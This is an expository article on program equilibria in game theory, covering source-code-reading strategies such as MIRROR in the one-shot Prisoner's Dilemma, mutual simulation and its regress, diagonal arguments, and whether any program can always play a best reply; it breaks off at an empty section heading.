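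The other way counts only what the choice can cause. The opponent cooperates with some probability *r* whatever the player does. C then earns 2*r* and D earns 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*, so D is better by one unit, in agreement with the dominance argument. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if he foresaw that the player would take it alone. The closed box is already full or empty when the player chooses, yet people who take only that box usually end up richer. Binmore later published a long rebuttal of the argument from similarity.

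Howard's model avoids this dispute, because no program has to infer its opponent's choice from its own.

### Five MIRRORs and five defectors

Howard imagines a tournament in which the opponents are masked. A player cannot tell whether he has met an opponent before, but he receives the opponent's program as data. The tournament includes several copies of each program, and every player meets every other player once.

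Suppose there are five copies of MIRROR and five of ALWAYS D. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, which makes 13. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine opponents, which makes 9.

With *m* copies of MIRROR and *d* copies of ALWAYS D, each MIRROR scores 2(*m* − 1) + *d* and each defector scores *m* + *d* − 1, so a MIRROR scores *m* − 1 more than a defector. A single MIRROR therefore does as well as the defectors, and two or more do better.

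Suppose a share *p* of a very large population are MIRRORs and the rest are defectors. A MIRROR then averages 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* per game, while a defector averages 1. Howard treats payoffs as Darwinian fitness and assumes that programs copy themselves exactly, so a program that earns more leaves more copies. MIRROR therefore spreads from any share above zero, though slowly at first, since the averages are only 1.001 and 1 when one player in a thousand is a MIRROR. In a finite population, bad luck could easily remove the few MIRRORs before their advantage became significant.

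A population of MIRRORs is much harder to invade. Suppose invaders of any kind make up a share *e* of the population. A MIRROR gets 2 from each copy and at least 1 from each invader, because it defects against them, so it averages at least 2(1 − *e*) + *e* = 2 − *e*. An invader gets at most 1 from a MIRROR and at most 3 from another invader, so it averages at most (1 − *e*) + 3*e* = 1 + 2*e*. The MIRRORs do better whenever invaders make up less than a third of the population. Howard gives no threshold but concludes that a small group of invaders would die out after a few generations.

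Biologists call a program with this kind of resistance evolutionarily stable. Nakayama states the test in two parts. First, the program must be a best reply to itself. Second, if another program is an equally good reply to it, the original must do better against that program than that program does against its own copy. MIRROR passes the first part because it gets 2 against itself and no other program can get more than 1 against it, so the second part doesn't apply. ALWAYS D fails the second part. MIRROR is an equally good reply to ALWAYS D, but ALWAYS D gets 1 against MIRROR, while MIRROR gets 2 against its own copy.

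MIRROR is a stronger solution to the single game than TIT FOR TAT is to the repeated one, though Howard says that they solve their games in just the same sense. Every other program earns less than the MIRRORs in a population of MIRRORs, whereas a program that always cooperates earns exactly as much as the TIT FOR TATs in a population of TIT FOR TATs, so its numbers can grow by chance.

### An equilibrium between programs

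Rubinstein reaches the same result without a population, by asking what reason a player could give for cooperating. The player might say that he plays C if and only if his opponent does. This is not an algorithm, and it does not determine what two players who both follow it will do, because they satisfy it whether both play C or both play D. Or he might say that he plays C because his opponent will otherwise play D. Each player would then have to know the other's intentions, which depend on what he does. But Rubinstein finds nothing illogical in a player who cooperates if and only if his opponent is like him, and a self-recognising program can follow that rule.

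In the machine game, where each player chooses a program, MIRROR has these payoffs:

| | ALWAYS C | ALWAYS D | MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALWAYS C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **ALWAYS D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **MIRROR** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two players who both send MIRROR are in a Nash equilibrium, even when they can choose from all possible programs, because MIRROR defects against any other text. Two players who both send ALWAYS D are also in equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 from an opponent that always defects. So players who choose programs can sustain cooperation, but the equilibrium concept gives them no reason to choose it over defection.

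MIRROR does at least as well as ALWAYS D against every opponent in this table, but not against every possible opponent. If a program plays C against the exact text of ALWAYS D and D against everything else, ALWAYS D gets 3 against it and MIRROR gets 1.

The dominance argument still holds, because it applies to actions, not programs. A player who could send MIRROR and then override its output would play D. If both players could do this, both would play D and get 1 each, as in the original game.

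The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for people whose intentions are visible to others. A player who has shown that he intends to cooperate may still gain by changing his mind, so his opponent has little reason to rely on the intention. The difficulty disappears if the task is to design an agent that plays well, because the agent's program then fixes what it does. The encyclopedia credits Howard with an early discussion from this point of view.

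### One extra space

Variants of MIRROR such as TWO SPACES cooperate only with their own copies. A population of any one variant is as stable as a population of MIRRORs. The variants do much worse in a mixed population. If *k* variants are equally common, each averages a payoff of 1 + 1/*k*, which is 1.5 for two variants and 1.1 for ten.

Such a mixture tends not to last. A variant with a share *s* of the population averages 1 + *s*, so the most common variant grows fastest and eventually displaces the rest. Which variant wins depends only on their initial shares. Once one has taken over, changing even the layout of a program reduces its payoff from 2 to about 1.

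If two people have Howard's idea and write their programs separately, the programs will almost certainly defect against each other. For the programs to cooperate, the two people have to agree on a text beforehand or copy it from the same place. Howard admits that there is "a genuine problem" in how to cooperate with more opponents without being exploited by those who do not regard one as their own type.

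His tournament avoids part of the problem by including several copies of every program. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports on a real contest in which the programs could read each other's source code. The three highest-scoring of the 21 entries ignored the code and acted at random, the winner with a bias towards defecting. This is consistent with Howard's stability result, which concerns a population already made up of copies, but it suggests that reading code may help little when contestants have not coordinated on what to look for.

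### Twins, relatives and green beards

Another objection is that two players with the same program are really one individual, so they are not playing a game. Howard replies that a program could check just the subroutine its opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate if that subroutine matches its own. The two programs could otherwise be very different, and could even keep different records of earlier games, provided they did not consult those records when playing this one. Howard compares them to twins, who are separate individuals although they share their genes.

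Howard does not explain how a program would find out which subroutine its opponent uses. A program could cheat by containing the cooperative subroutine but never running it. One remedy is to cooperate only with programs that begin with certain fixed lines, which run the subroutine in every Prisoner's Dilemma and then stop. The rest of the program's text can then vary without affecting the result.

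Even so, the parts of the two programs that make the decision are identical. Howard's pair P and Q, which cooperate with each other but not with their own copies, are a better answer to the objection.

P and Q also help with the suggestion that MIRROR is merely an example of altruism between relatives. Howard argues that relatives who share genes are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma in the first place. What matters to a gene that both players carry is the sum of their payoffs, so he replaces each payoff with that sum:

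| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

C is now better by one unit whatever the other player does, so there is no longer a dilemma. Two MIRRORs, however, cooperate under the original payoffs, which include only a player's own earnings. P and Q also cooperate under those payoffs, although they are not related.

A closer parallel in biology is the green-beard effect, a hypothetical case in which a single gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also make them altruistic towards anyone who has the label. But a mutant may have the beard without the altruism. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mutant would get 3 from each altruist, while the altruists would get only 2 from one another, so the mutant would spread.

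MIRROR is safe from such mutants because, as Howard puts it, the label is the gene itself. A cheat would need exactly the same text as MIRROR yet behave differently on the same input, which is impossible. In 1988 Howard doubted that green beards existed in nature, and he thought it even less likely that organisms ever recognised sections of genetic code directly.

This protection depends on the tournament's rules, which must ensure that the text a player reads is the one his opponent runs. Nakayama explicitly limits his analysis to "honest players" and gives the "sucker punch" mutant described by the economist A. J. Robson as a contrasting example of lying or cheating. Robson also described "secret handshake" mutants, which recognise one another by a signal instead of their code. Anyone who can copy the signal can imitate them, so they are open to the same kind of fraud as green beards.

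### Nakayama's families of programs

Nakayama wanted a program that could cooperate with more than its exact copies. He starts from a definition that seems circular, in which the program should recognise an opponent as a program that can recognise an opponent as a program that can recognise an opponent, and so on. He uses Kleene's theorem to obtain a kinship-recognising program that meets this definition without circularity. Let *x* be such a program and let *y* be kin to it. The two differ only in idle instructions, so *y* also plays C against the kin of *x* and D against everyone else. Since *x* and *y* have the same kin, *y* is a kinship-recognising program too. So *x* cooperates only with kinship-recognising programs, although it never has to examine what its opponents can recognise.

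The families of kin are large. With two different idle instructions, there are 2ⁿ ways to add *n* of them to the end of a program, and *n* can be any whole number.

These programs are stable as a set. No single member passes the two-part test for evolutionary stability, because the others do just as well against it as it does against itself. Nakayama therefore tests the whole set, requiring that all members earn the same against one another, that every pair be in equilibrium, and that any outsider that is a best reply to a member earn less against its own copy than the member earns against that outsider. With the payoffs used here, members get 2 from one another and outsiders get at most 1 from a member, so no outsider is a best reply and the last condition holds automatically.

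A mutant with an extra idle instruction at its end still gets 2, so Nakayama has answered the objection about the extra space for one kind of edit, but any other edit still produces a stranger. He calls his program one of the "logically maximal" extensions of self-recognition, but there is no largest extension of this kind. No decidable relation covers all the programs that behave alike, so there are always two families whose members behave identically without being kin. Declaring those two families kin gives a wider relation that a program can still check.

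Nakayama also considers self-sacrificing programs such as ONE SPACE, which cooperates with MIRROR even though MIRROR defects against it, and defects against its own copy. If a share *p* of the population are MIRRORs and the rest are ONE SPACEs, MIRRORs average 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*, and ONE SPACEs average 1 − *p*. ONE SPACE always averages two units less than MIRROR, so it dies out.

Nakayama finds it somewhat surprising that every kinship-recognising program has such an altruistic counterpart. He attributes this to bounded rationality, because the counterpart could not exist if programs could recognise every program that behaved as they did. He also suggests that the counterpart's extinction would explain why one-sided altruism is uncommon in real life. The model seems too limited to support that explanation. ONE SPACE helps MIRROR only because it contains an out-of-date copy of MIRROR's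 text, which seems to have little in common with people making sacrifices for others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson sought wider cooperation with programs that respond to what an opponent would do instead of checking for a particular text. One is based on David Gauthier's rule of cooperating if the other player would cooperate in return and otherwise defecting. Danielson could only approximate the rule, but his version cooperates with its own copy and with ALWAYS C, and defects against ALWAYS D. Another of his programs cooperates only if the opponent would also punish defection, so it gets 3 from ALWAYS C instead of 2. Such programs don't need an agreed text, but they cannot be coherently paired with some opponents, whereas MIRROR always gives an answer because comparing two finite texts always ends.

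### How much of Rapoport's argument survives

Players who meet only once can also cooperate without reading each other's code if they have other information about each other. *Effective choice in the single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Nauta and Hoekstra, 1995) cites Howard's paper but studies a tournament in which each pair meets once and each player knows how his current opponent behaved in earlier games with others. Nauta and Hoekstra found that cooperation was worthwhile as long as the outcomes of those games were common knowledge. A player who defects damages his reputation with future opponents. MIRROR does not rely on such a record and would cooperate with a copy even if the tournament consisted of a single match.

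Howard claims that in his model Rapoport's argument "becomes completely clear" and that it offers a possible solution to the single game. The model does support the idea that similarity can be a reason to cooperate, but similarity alone is not enough. Two copies of ALWAYS D are certain to make the same choice, and they get 1 each. Two players who are bound to choose alike could end up at either (C, C) or (D, D), and Rapoport's argument assumes that Row can still decide which.

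In the machine game, a player makes that decision earlier, when he chooses which program to send. He can justify sending MIRROR as an ordinary best reply. If his opponent sends MIRROR, then MIRROR earns 2 and any other program earns at most 1. He does not have to believe that his choice will make his opponent choose the same program. If he thinks his opponent will send MIRROR with probability *p* and ALWAYS D otherwise, he can expect 1 + *p* from MIRROR and 1 from ALWAYS D.

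In Rapoport's game, Row knows that Column is rational but cannot inspect a program to see how Column will reason, and neither player can commit in advance to a rule that the other can read. The voter in Howard's example likewise cannot see the reasoning of the people he hopes are like him. Howard's result requires visible code and a prior choice of program, so it gives these players no reason to cooperate. It also leaves unresolved the dispute between the two ways of calculating the expected payoffs of C and D.

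## Can a program predict every opponent it meets?

MIRROR cooperates without predicting what its opponent will do. Prediction is harder to avoid in other games, such as the Battle of the Sexes, where a player needs to know whether the other will choose a or b. A player cannot find this out by simulating its opponent if the opponent is simulating it too.

Better programming cannot solve the problem, as counting steps shows. Suppose *p* runs *q* to the end before choosing an action. Then *p* takes more steps than *q*, because it carries out all of *q*'s steps and some of its own. If *q* also runs *p* to the end, *q* takes more steps than *p*. Two finite numbers cannot each be larger than the other, so at least one of the programs never halts. The other program is waiting for it, so it never halts either.

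This argument applies only to programs that predict each other's moves by running each other. A simulator can finish its run if its opponent decides in some other way. MIRROR, for example, compares the two programs' texts and plays D against a simulator, and the simulator finishes soon afterwards.

### Computing the opponent's output

Rubinstein shows that a single program can compute any opponent's output against it, provided that the opponent produces one. This program, PREDICTOR, halts against an opponent *m* exactly when *m* halts against PREDICTOR, and it then prints the same output as *m*.

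To simulate *m*, PREDICTOR has to give *m* the text of PREDICTOR as input, but it receives only the text of *m*. Rubinstein's program therefore generates all possible programs in order and applies a self-recognition test to each until it finds its own text, which is certain to appear eventually. PREDICTOR then uses a universal machine to run *m* on this text and copies the output. The search is unnecessary because, by Kleene's theorem, a program can obtain its own text directly.

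PREDICTOR prints C against ALWAYS C, and D against ALWAYS D and MIRROR. PREDICTOR runs forever against a copy of itself. This is consistent with Rubinstein's result, because the copy produces no output to predict.

A player waiting for PREDICTOR's answer cannot tell whether one is coming. This matters under Rubinstein's rule that a program that never halts takes a default action. If an opponent never halts and its default action is D, the right forecast is D, but PREDICTOR never prints it.

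No program can always halt and correctly predict, for every opponent, whether that opponent halts against it. If such a program *h* existed, one could write an opponent that obtains its own text, runs *h* on it and does the opposite of what *h* predicts, as in the proof of the halting problem. The prediction would then be wrong, so *h* cannot exist.

The halting problem leads to the same conclusion, even if no opponent is designed to mislead *h*. For any program *r* and input *x*, there is an opponent that ignores the text it receives and runs *r* on *x*. A correct report on this opponent would show whether *r* halts on *x*. If *h* were always correct, it could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

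### A program that contradicts every prediction

Rubinstein also constructs a diagonal program whose output differs from every prediction that an opponent makes of it. In a game with two actions, this program, here called DIAGONAL, obtains its own text, runs its opponent on it, and plays the other action. It plays D against ALWAYS C, and C against ALWAYS D and MIRROR. Any opponent that halts with a prediction of DIAGONAL's action is wrong. (Rubinstein's printed proofs of this result and of the one about halting each name the wrong computation at one step, but both are easy to correct.)

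PREDICTOR and DIAGONAL can both exist, even though PREDICTOR is designed to match its opponent's output and DIAGONAL is designed to differ from it. When they meet, PREDICTOR runs DIAGONAL, which runs PREDICTOR, and so on, so neither ever halts and PREDICTOR never makes a prediction that could be false.

Other observers can predict DIAGONAL easily. A referee with both texts can run DIAGONAL against ALWAYS C and see it play D. Even an opponent can predict DIAGONAL's action if it keeps the forecast separate from its own move. For example, a program can write the forecast D on a spare part of its tape and then play C, and DIAGONAL will play D as forecast. Another diagonal program could read the written forecast and play the opposite, but with only two actions it could not differ from both the forecast D and the move C.

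In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven had argued for the same limit in predicting people. He imagined someone whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. If this person knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows, he can reproduce the prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if they all have causes. But he added that someone with *n* alternatives can prove at most *n* − 1 predictors wrong at once.

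David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. But the predictor has to follow the avoider's calculation, and the avoider has to duplicate the predictor's, so each needs more computing than the other has, as with two programs that simulate each other. If only the predictor finishes, his prediction is correct. If he does not finish, he can only guess.

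Scriven could answer that the avoider keeps calculating for as long as he needs. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then do so too, and neither would ever stop. They do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle. Turing's definition, however, allows a machine to run for ever, and PREDICTOR and DIAGONAL both do so when they meet. This gives Scriven little support, because he was describing people who eventually choose.

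### A fast program against a slow one

Howard imagines "superior" programs that run on a fast computer and "inferior" ones that run on a slow computer, with the same time limit for each game. A superior program therefore always has time to work out how an inferior one will play against it. It can use a strategy Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT, which is to play whatever it forecasts that the inferior program will play. PREDICTOR does the same, but here the time limit guarantees that the program reaches a forecast.

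The inferior program faces Newcomb's problem, with TAT-FOR-TAT as the predictor. If it plays C, TAT-FOR-TAT has forecast C and plays C, so both get 2. If it plays D, both get 1. D still dominates C, but playing D would yield 3 only if TAT-FOR-TAT wrongly forecast C, and its forecasts are never wrong.

Choosing C is not paradoxical for the programmer who writes the inferior program. TAT-FOR-TAT makes its forecast by running that program, so what the programmer writes causes the forecast. In Newcomb's original problem, the player chooses only after the predictor has acted, and Howard's tournament does not settle what that player should do.

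When TAT-FOR-TAT forecasts that its opponent will play C, it gives up a possible gain, because it could play D and get 3 instead of 2. Howard describes it as a first-level strategy in Nigel Howard's metagame theory, where a player chooses a rule for responding to the other's action instead of choosing an action. A player benefits from following such a rule when opponents know about it.

Howard shows how inferior programs could recognise TAT-FOR-TAT. If the people who write them have a listing of TAT-FOR-TAT, each can store it in his program, which cooperates if the opponent's text matches the listing or the program's own text, and otherwise defects. If several people do this separately, their programs cooperate with TAT-FOR-TAT but defect against one another. Howard also assumes that TAT-FOR-TAT recognises its own copies, since it would not have time to simulate a program as fast as itself.

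For example, suppose there are two copies of TAT-FOR-TAT and two of each of three different inferior programs, and every player meets the other seven once. Each TAT-FOR-TAT gets 2 from every opponent, for a total of 14. Each inferior program gets 2 from both TAT-FOR-TATs and from its own copy, but only 1 from each of the other four, for a total of 10. The superior programs do best because the inferior ones are all written to trust the text of the same superior program.

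### Why no program is at the top

Howard also considers dropping the fixed time limit and requiring only that every program stop eventually. A program can then simulate *N* steps of its opponent. If the opponent has not halted by then, the program plays D; otherwise it plays TAT-FOR-TAT. Larger values of *N* give a hierarchy of programs. Howard says that however complicated a program is, another can forecast its moves, but that there is "no godlike program superior to all others".

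Both claims are correct, although raising *N* is not always enough. An opponent could find the value of *N* in the text it receives and count past *N* before choosing an action. This opponent always stops, but no program that simulates a fixed number of steps can simulate it to the end. To forecast it, a program can store its text, run it to the end when the two meet, and play D against every other opponent. This program always stops because the opponent does.

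The same method shows that no program that always stops can predict every other such program. For any such program *p*, an opponent can store the text of *p*, run *p* on the opponent's own text when the two meet, and play the action that *p* does not output. This opponent also always stops, and *p*'s output is a wrong prediction of its action.

Some forecaster can predict any given program that always stops, but no forecaster that always stops can predict every opponent. Scriven made a similar point by comparing his argument with Gödel's theorem. The theorem shows that each system of a certain kind, however much one strengthens it, leaves some formula unprovable, but it does not produce one formula that is unprovable in every system. Scriven says that more knowledge likewise makes new predictions possible but always leaves other choices unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson accept that every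 predictor has some avoider who can escape it, but they reject the stronger claim that one avoider can escape every predictor.

A forecaster can also predict every opponent in a class if they share a known limit on running time. If they all stop within 1,000 steps when playing against it, it can forecast each one by simulating 1,000 steps. Such a forecaster takes more than 1,000 steps itself, so it cannot forecast its own copy this way.

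The ability to predict an opponent does not guarantee cooperation. When two of Howard's *N*-step programs meet, both defect, whatever their step limits. The program with the smaller limit runs out of steps before its simulation of the other finishes, because the simulated opponent is still simulating it, so it defects. The other program either reaches this defection in its own simulation and copies it, or runs out of steps and defects anyway. To cooperate, they would have to recognise each other's texts, as Howard's inferior programs recognise TAT-FOR-TAT.

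### Ending the regress by chance

All these programs are deterministic. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes Oesterheld's 2019 program, which uses randomness to stop the regress. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates in the simulation.

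When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but sooner or later one of them cooperates without simulating anything. The program that was simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back to the original players. If ε is 0.1, a player runs nine nested simulations on average. But with the same ε, the program also cooperates with ALWAYS D one time in ten, so it averages 0.9 instead of 1.

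The method does not extend directly to three players. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program that simulates both opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. With ε at 0.1 this is 1.8, so the simulations can multiply faster than they end. Their solution applies when the players share a sequence of random numbers. Each program removes one or more numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it to a program it simulates. This brings the simulated program closer to the first number below ε, where a program acts without simulating anyone, and so limits how deep the simulations can go.

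Randomness can also weaken the diagonal argument. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions about the probability that a program produces a given output, even when the program consults the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "liar" program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make that probability 0, and always answering no would make it 1, so either answer would be false. The oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, so the liar prints 1 exactly half the time. The oracle's rules allow either answer when the probability is exactly one half.

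Such oracles exist as mathematical objects, but no ordinary program can replace them. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), some are limit computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that approach each of the oracle's answer probabilities, but there is no general way to tell when a guess is close enough.

### Learning from past behaviour

Players can also try to predict each other without reading any code. Montagna and Osherson (1999), in *Learning to Coordinate; a Recursion Theoretic Perspective*, studied pairs of players who choose 0 or 1 in each of infinitely many rounds and try to make the same choice. Before each round, they know only the choices made in earlier rounds. They learn each other if, from some round on, their choices always match.

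The regress of simulations cannot arise here, because a player's next choice depends only on rounds that are already over. But for the same reason, an opponent can easily avoid matching a player whose rule is computable and always gives an answer. The opponent's program can include the same rule, use it to compute the player's next choice, and make the other one. Their choices never match, so no such player can learn to predict every opponent.

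Two players can also fail to learn each other even when neither is trying to prevent it. Suppose a copycat repeats its opponent's previous choice. It learns any player who always makes the same choice, after at most one mistake. But if one copycat starts with 0 and another starts with 1, they swap numbers every round and never match.

The main result of Montagna and Osherson is that there are two incompatible collections of players. The members of each collection all learn one another, but any player who learns every member of one collection learns no member of the other.

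Case, Jain and colleagues (2003), in *On Learning to Coordinate*, cite another of their results, that no player who always gives an answer can learn everyone that another such player learns and someone else as well. This is because if players A and B ever respond differently to the same sequence of moves, a third player can open with that sequence and see which of them it has met. From then on it computes that player's choices, matching them if it has met A and doing the opposite if it has met B. A therefore learns this third player but B does not, and reversing the roles gives a player that B learns but A does not.

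A few random choices help here too. If two copycats are out of step, one of them can replace a copied choice with a coin toss, which brings them into step half the time. Case and colleagues prove more generally that a limited number of random bits lets a computable player learn to coordinate with a wider range of players.

Matching is the only aim in these models, so a player who predicts correctly also does well. In most games a player must also choose a good reply, and this may make him harder to predict. Nachbar (1996) considers players in a repeated game who each optimise against their beliefs about the other's strategy. He found that a potential conflict between prediction and optimisation is an obstacle to proving that players with cautious beliefs learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

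## Is there a program that always plays a best reply?

A player can choose a best reply without correctly forecasting its opponent's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ALWAYS D makes no forecast, yet D is a best reply to whatever its opponent does. The same kind of program exists for any game in which one action dominates. In other games, part of a forecast may be enough. If one action is best against two of an opponent's three options, a player only has to find out whether the opponent will take the third. The limits on prediction therefore leave open whether some program could play a best reply to every opponent.

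A program always plays a best reply if, whatever program it faces, its action is a best reply to the action the opponent takes in the same match.

### Binmore's Liar

In 1987 Binmore argued that no Turing machine can be perfectly rational. Markose (2003), in *Novelty And Surprises In Complex Adaptive System (CAS) Dynamics*, connects Binmore's argument with Gödel's use of the Liar. In the original paradox, the Liar says that what he is saying is false. In a game, the Liar is a player who works out what his opponent will do and then acts to make that move a mistake.

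Matching Pennies gives a simple example of the argument. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. Suppose player 1 had a perfectly rational program R, which always halted and always matched player 2's coin. As player 2, the Liar obtains its own text, runs R on it, and shows the opposite side. R halts, so the Liar halts too, and the coins differ. R has not played a best reply, so no such program exists. Contradicting R is also in the Liar's interest, since it wins 1 whenever it does so.

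R could avoid being wrong only by never answering. Gödel's theorem has the same form. Gödel constructed a formula of arithmetic that amounts to the claim that the formula itself has no proof. If a formal system proved the formula, it could also prove the formula's negation, so a consistent system does not prove it. Markose says that Binmore saw why this matters for game theory. The machine gives no answer because any answer would lead to a contradiction, not because its reasoning is bad.

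Unlike a formal system, which can leave a question undecided, a player in a game has to move. If R runs forever, the modeller must still decide what counts as its action.

### Anderlini's theorem

Anderlini's first result in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* is a theorem that no Turing machine always plays the right strategy given its opponent's choice. His machines already have all the relevant information, so giving them more would not help.

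The diagonal method that Rubinstein uses gives a short proof that no program always plays a best reply. Let *p* be any machine, and choose a game in which no action is a best reply to everything the opponent can do. The opponent obtains its own text and computes what *p* does when given the game and that text. It then takes an action to which *p*'s action is not a best reply. If *p* also receives its own text as input, the opponent can supply that too. If *p* never halts, it has not played any strategy, so it has not played a best reply.

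The last step counts a program that never halts as failing to play a best reply. Under Rubinstein's rule, such a program takes its default action, which may happen to be a best reply, so some programs do always play a best reply in particular games. This is compatible with Anderlini's theorem if the machine's input includes the payoff table, because a single machine then has to play a best reply in every game, and failing in one game is enough to rule it out.

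### The Battle of the Sexes with two default rules

In the Battle of the Sexes, each player's best reply is to do what the other does. A program passes the test if it always ends up with the same action as its opponent. PREDICTOR, which runs its opponent on PREDICTOR's own text and copies the output, is an obvious candidate. Rubinstein shows that it succeeds when the default action is b for both players:

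| Opponent against PREDICTOR | PREDICTOR | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| prints a | prints a | a, a |
| prints b | prints b | b, b |
| prints something that is not an action | prints the same | b, b |
| never halts | never halts | b, b |

The actions match in every row, so PREDICTOR always plays a best reply, whichever player sends it. This holds even against DIAGONAL, which is designed to do the opposite of its opponent. The two programs simulate each other forever and both players take b, so PREDICTOR plays a best reply even though its simulation never determines DIAGONAL's action.

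Now let the default be a for player 1 and b for player 2. When PREDICTOR meets DIAGONAL, the players take different actions and get 0 each. No other program does better against DIAGONAL. Suppose player 1 sends any program *p* and player 2 sends DIAGONAL. If *p* prints a or b, DIAGONAL plays the other action. If *p* prints something that is not an action, player 1 takes a by default, and DIAGONAL can respond with b. If *p* never halts, DIAGONAL never halts either, and the defaults are a and b. The actions never match, so player 1 gets 0 whatever *p* is. The same argument works with the players exchanged.

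DIAGONAL succeeds, but it also gets 0 in every match. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no program can always reply correctly even to opponents that are not designed to mislead it. Take an opponent that ignores its input, runs some program *r* on *x*, and prints a if *r* halts. If *r* never halts, neither does the opponent, and player 2 takes b by default.

Suppose that *p*, as player 1, always played a best reply to such opponents. It would have to play b exactly when *r* does not halt on *x*. Since player 1's default is a, *p* could play b only by printing it. One could then decide whether *r* halts on *x* by running *r* on *x* alongside *p* against this opponent until either *r* halts or *p* prints b. That would solve the halting problem, so *p* cannot exist.

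When both defaults are b, PREDICTOR replies correctly to all these opponents without solving the halting problem. If *r* never halts, PREDICTOR never halts either, so player 1 plays his default, b, which is the correct reply.

### A game in which equal defaults do not help

Rubinstein also gives a game in which player 1 has no such program although both players have the same default action, b. Player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two:

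| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's best reply to a is a, and his best reply to b is c. His default, b, is never a best reply, because a gives him a higher payoff in both columns. To always play a best reply, his program would therefore have to halt against every opponent, including those that never halt, and print a if player 2 takes a and c if player 2 takes b.

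For any candidate *p*, player 2 can send a program *q* that obtains its own text, runs *p* on it, and responds as follows:

| Result of *p* | Result of *q* | Actions taken | Player 1 gets | His best reply would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prints a | prints b | a, b | 1 | 2 |
| prints c | prints a | c, a | 0 | 3 |
| prints b or something that is not an action | prints b | b, b | 0 | 2 |
| never halts | never halts | b, b | 0 | 2 |

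Player 1 fails to play a best reply in every row, so no program passes the test for him.

Player 2, however, has a dominant action. Against player 1's three actions, a gives him 3, 1 and 2, while b gives him 2, 0 and 0. In every row of the second table except the one where *p* prints c, *q* leaves player 2 with a worse action than a. If player 1 could rule out opponents that do this, he could send a program that always plays a, and get 3. So the example shows that player 1 cannot handle every possible opponent, but not that he would have trouble with a sensible one. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) shows that rational play is possible under suitable restrictions on the games and opponents.

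### When a default action is enough

Rubinstein observes that if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, as they do in the Battle of the Sexes with both defaults at b, each player has a program that always plays a best reply. Such a program, here called REPLIER, obtains its own text, runs its opponent on it, and prints a best reply to the action the opponent prints. If the opponent prints something that is not an action, REPLIER prints a best reply to the opponent's default. If the opponent never halts, neither does REPLIER, so both players take their default actions, which are best replies to each other.

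For one player's REPLIER to work, only his own default has to be a best reply to the other player's default. In Matching Pennies, suppose both players' default is heads. Player 1 wants to match, so his default is a best reply to player 2's. His REPLIER beats every program player 2 could send, so player 2 has no program that always plays a best reply. It beats even the Liar, because the two programs simulate each other forever and both coins then count as heads. In the game with three rows, changing player 1's default from b to c would give him a program that passes the test, because c is his best reply to player 2's default. The new pair of defaults would not be a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 would rather play a against c.

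A player whose default action is not a best reply to his opponent's default can pass the test only if he has an action that is a best reply to everything. If he has none, each of his actions is a mistake against some opposing action. An opponent's program can run the player's program and respond to its output with the action that makes that output a mistake. If the player's program runs forever, so does the opponent's, and the player fails because both defaults are played and his is not a best reply.

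This condition gives a quick answer for any finite table. In the Battle of the Sexes, there are programs that pass for two of the four pairs of default actions, (a, a) and (b, b). In the game with three rows, player 1 has a program that passes for two of the six pairs, (a, a) and (c, b).

When two REPLIERs meet, neither halts, so both play their default actions, and whoever chose those defaults has determined the outcome. This happens even if both players would prefer another equilibrium. *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (Anderlini, 1995) uses a game in which two players get 3 each if both choose one action, 2 each if both choose another, and nothing if they choose differently. If the default for both is the action that leads to 2, two REPLIERs get 2 each, although each has played a best reply.

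### A rule that no referee could apply

A referee could not always apply Rubinstein's default rule, because no general method can establish that a program will never halt. In the cases where PREDICTOR and REPLIER succeed, the referee faces the problem that no program can solve, instead of the player.

Anderlini's 1995 model treats these programs differently. Its players exchange messages instead of reading each other's code. He numbers the actions from 0 and divides a program's output by the number of actions, and the remainder gives the action played, so every output counts as a legal action. With three actions, for example, an output of 7 means action 1. He assumes that each program that never halts does worse, against every opponent, than some program that halts.

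If this assumption also holds in the code-reading game, no program always plays a best reply in the Battle of the Sexes. Against DIAGONAL, a program either prints the wrong action or runs forever, when it could have done better by halting.

Howard's looser tournament rule, that every program must stop eventually, has the same effect. Every program that always stops has an opponent that also always stops and takes the other action. A program can pass the test in the Battle of the Sexes only if it is allowed to run forever and doing so counts as playing the right action.

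### Failing the test without losing anything

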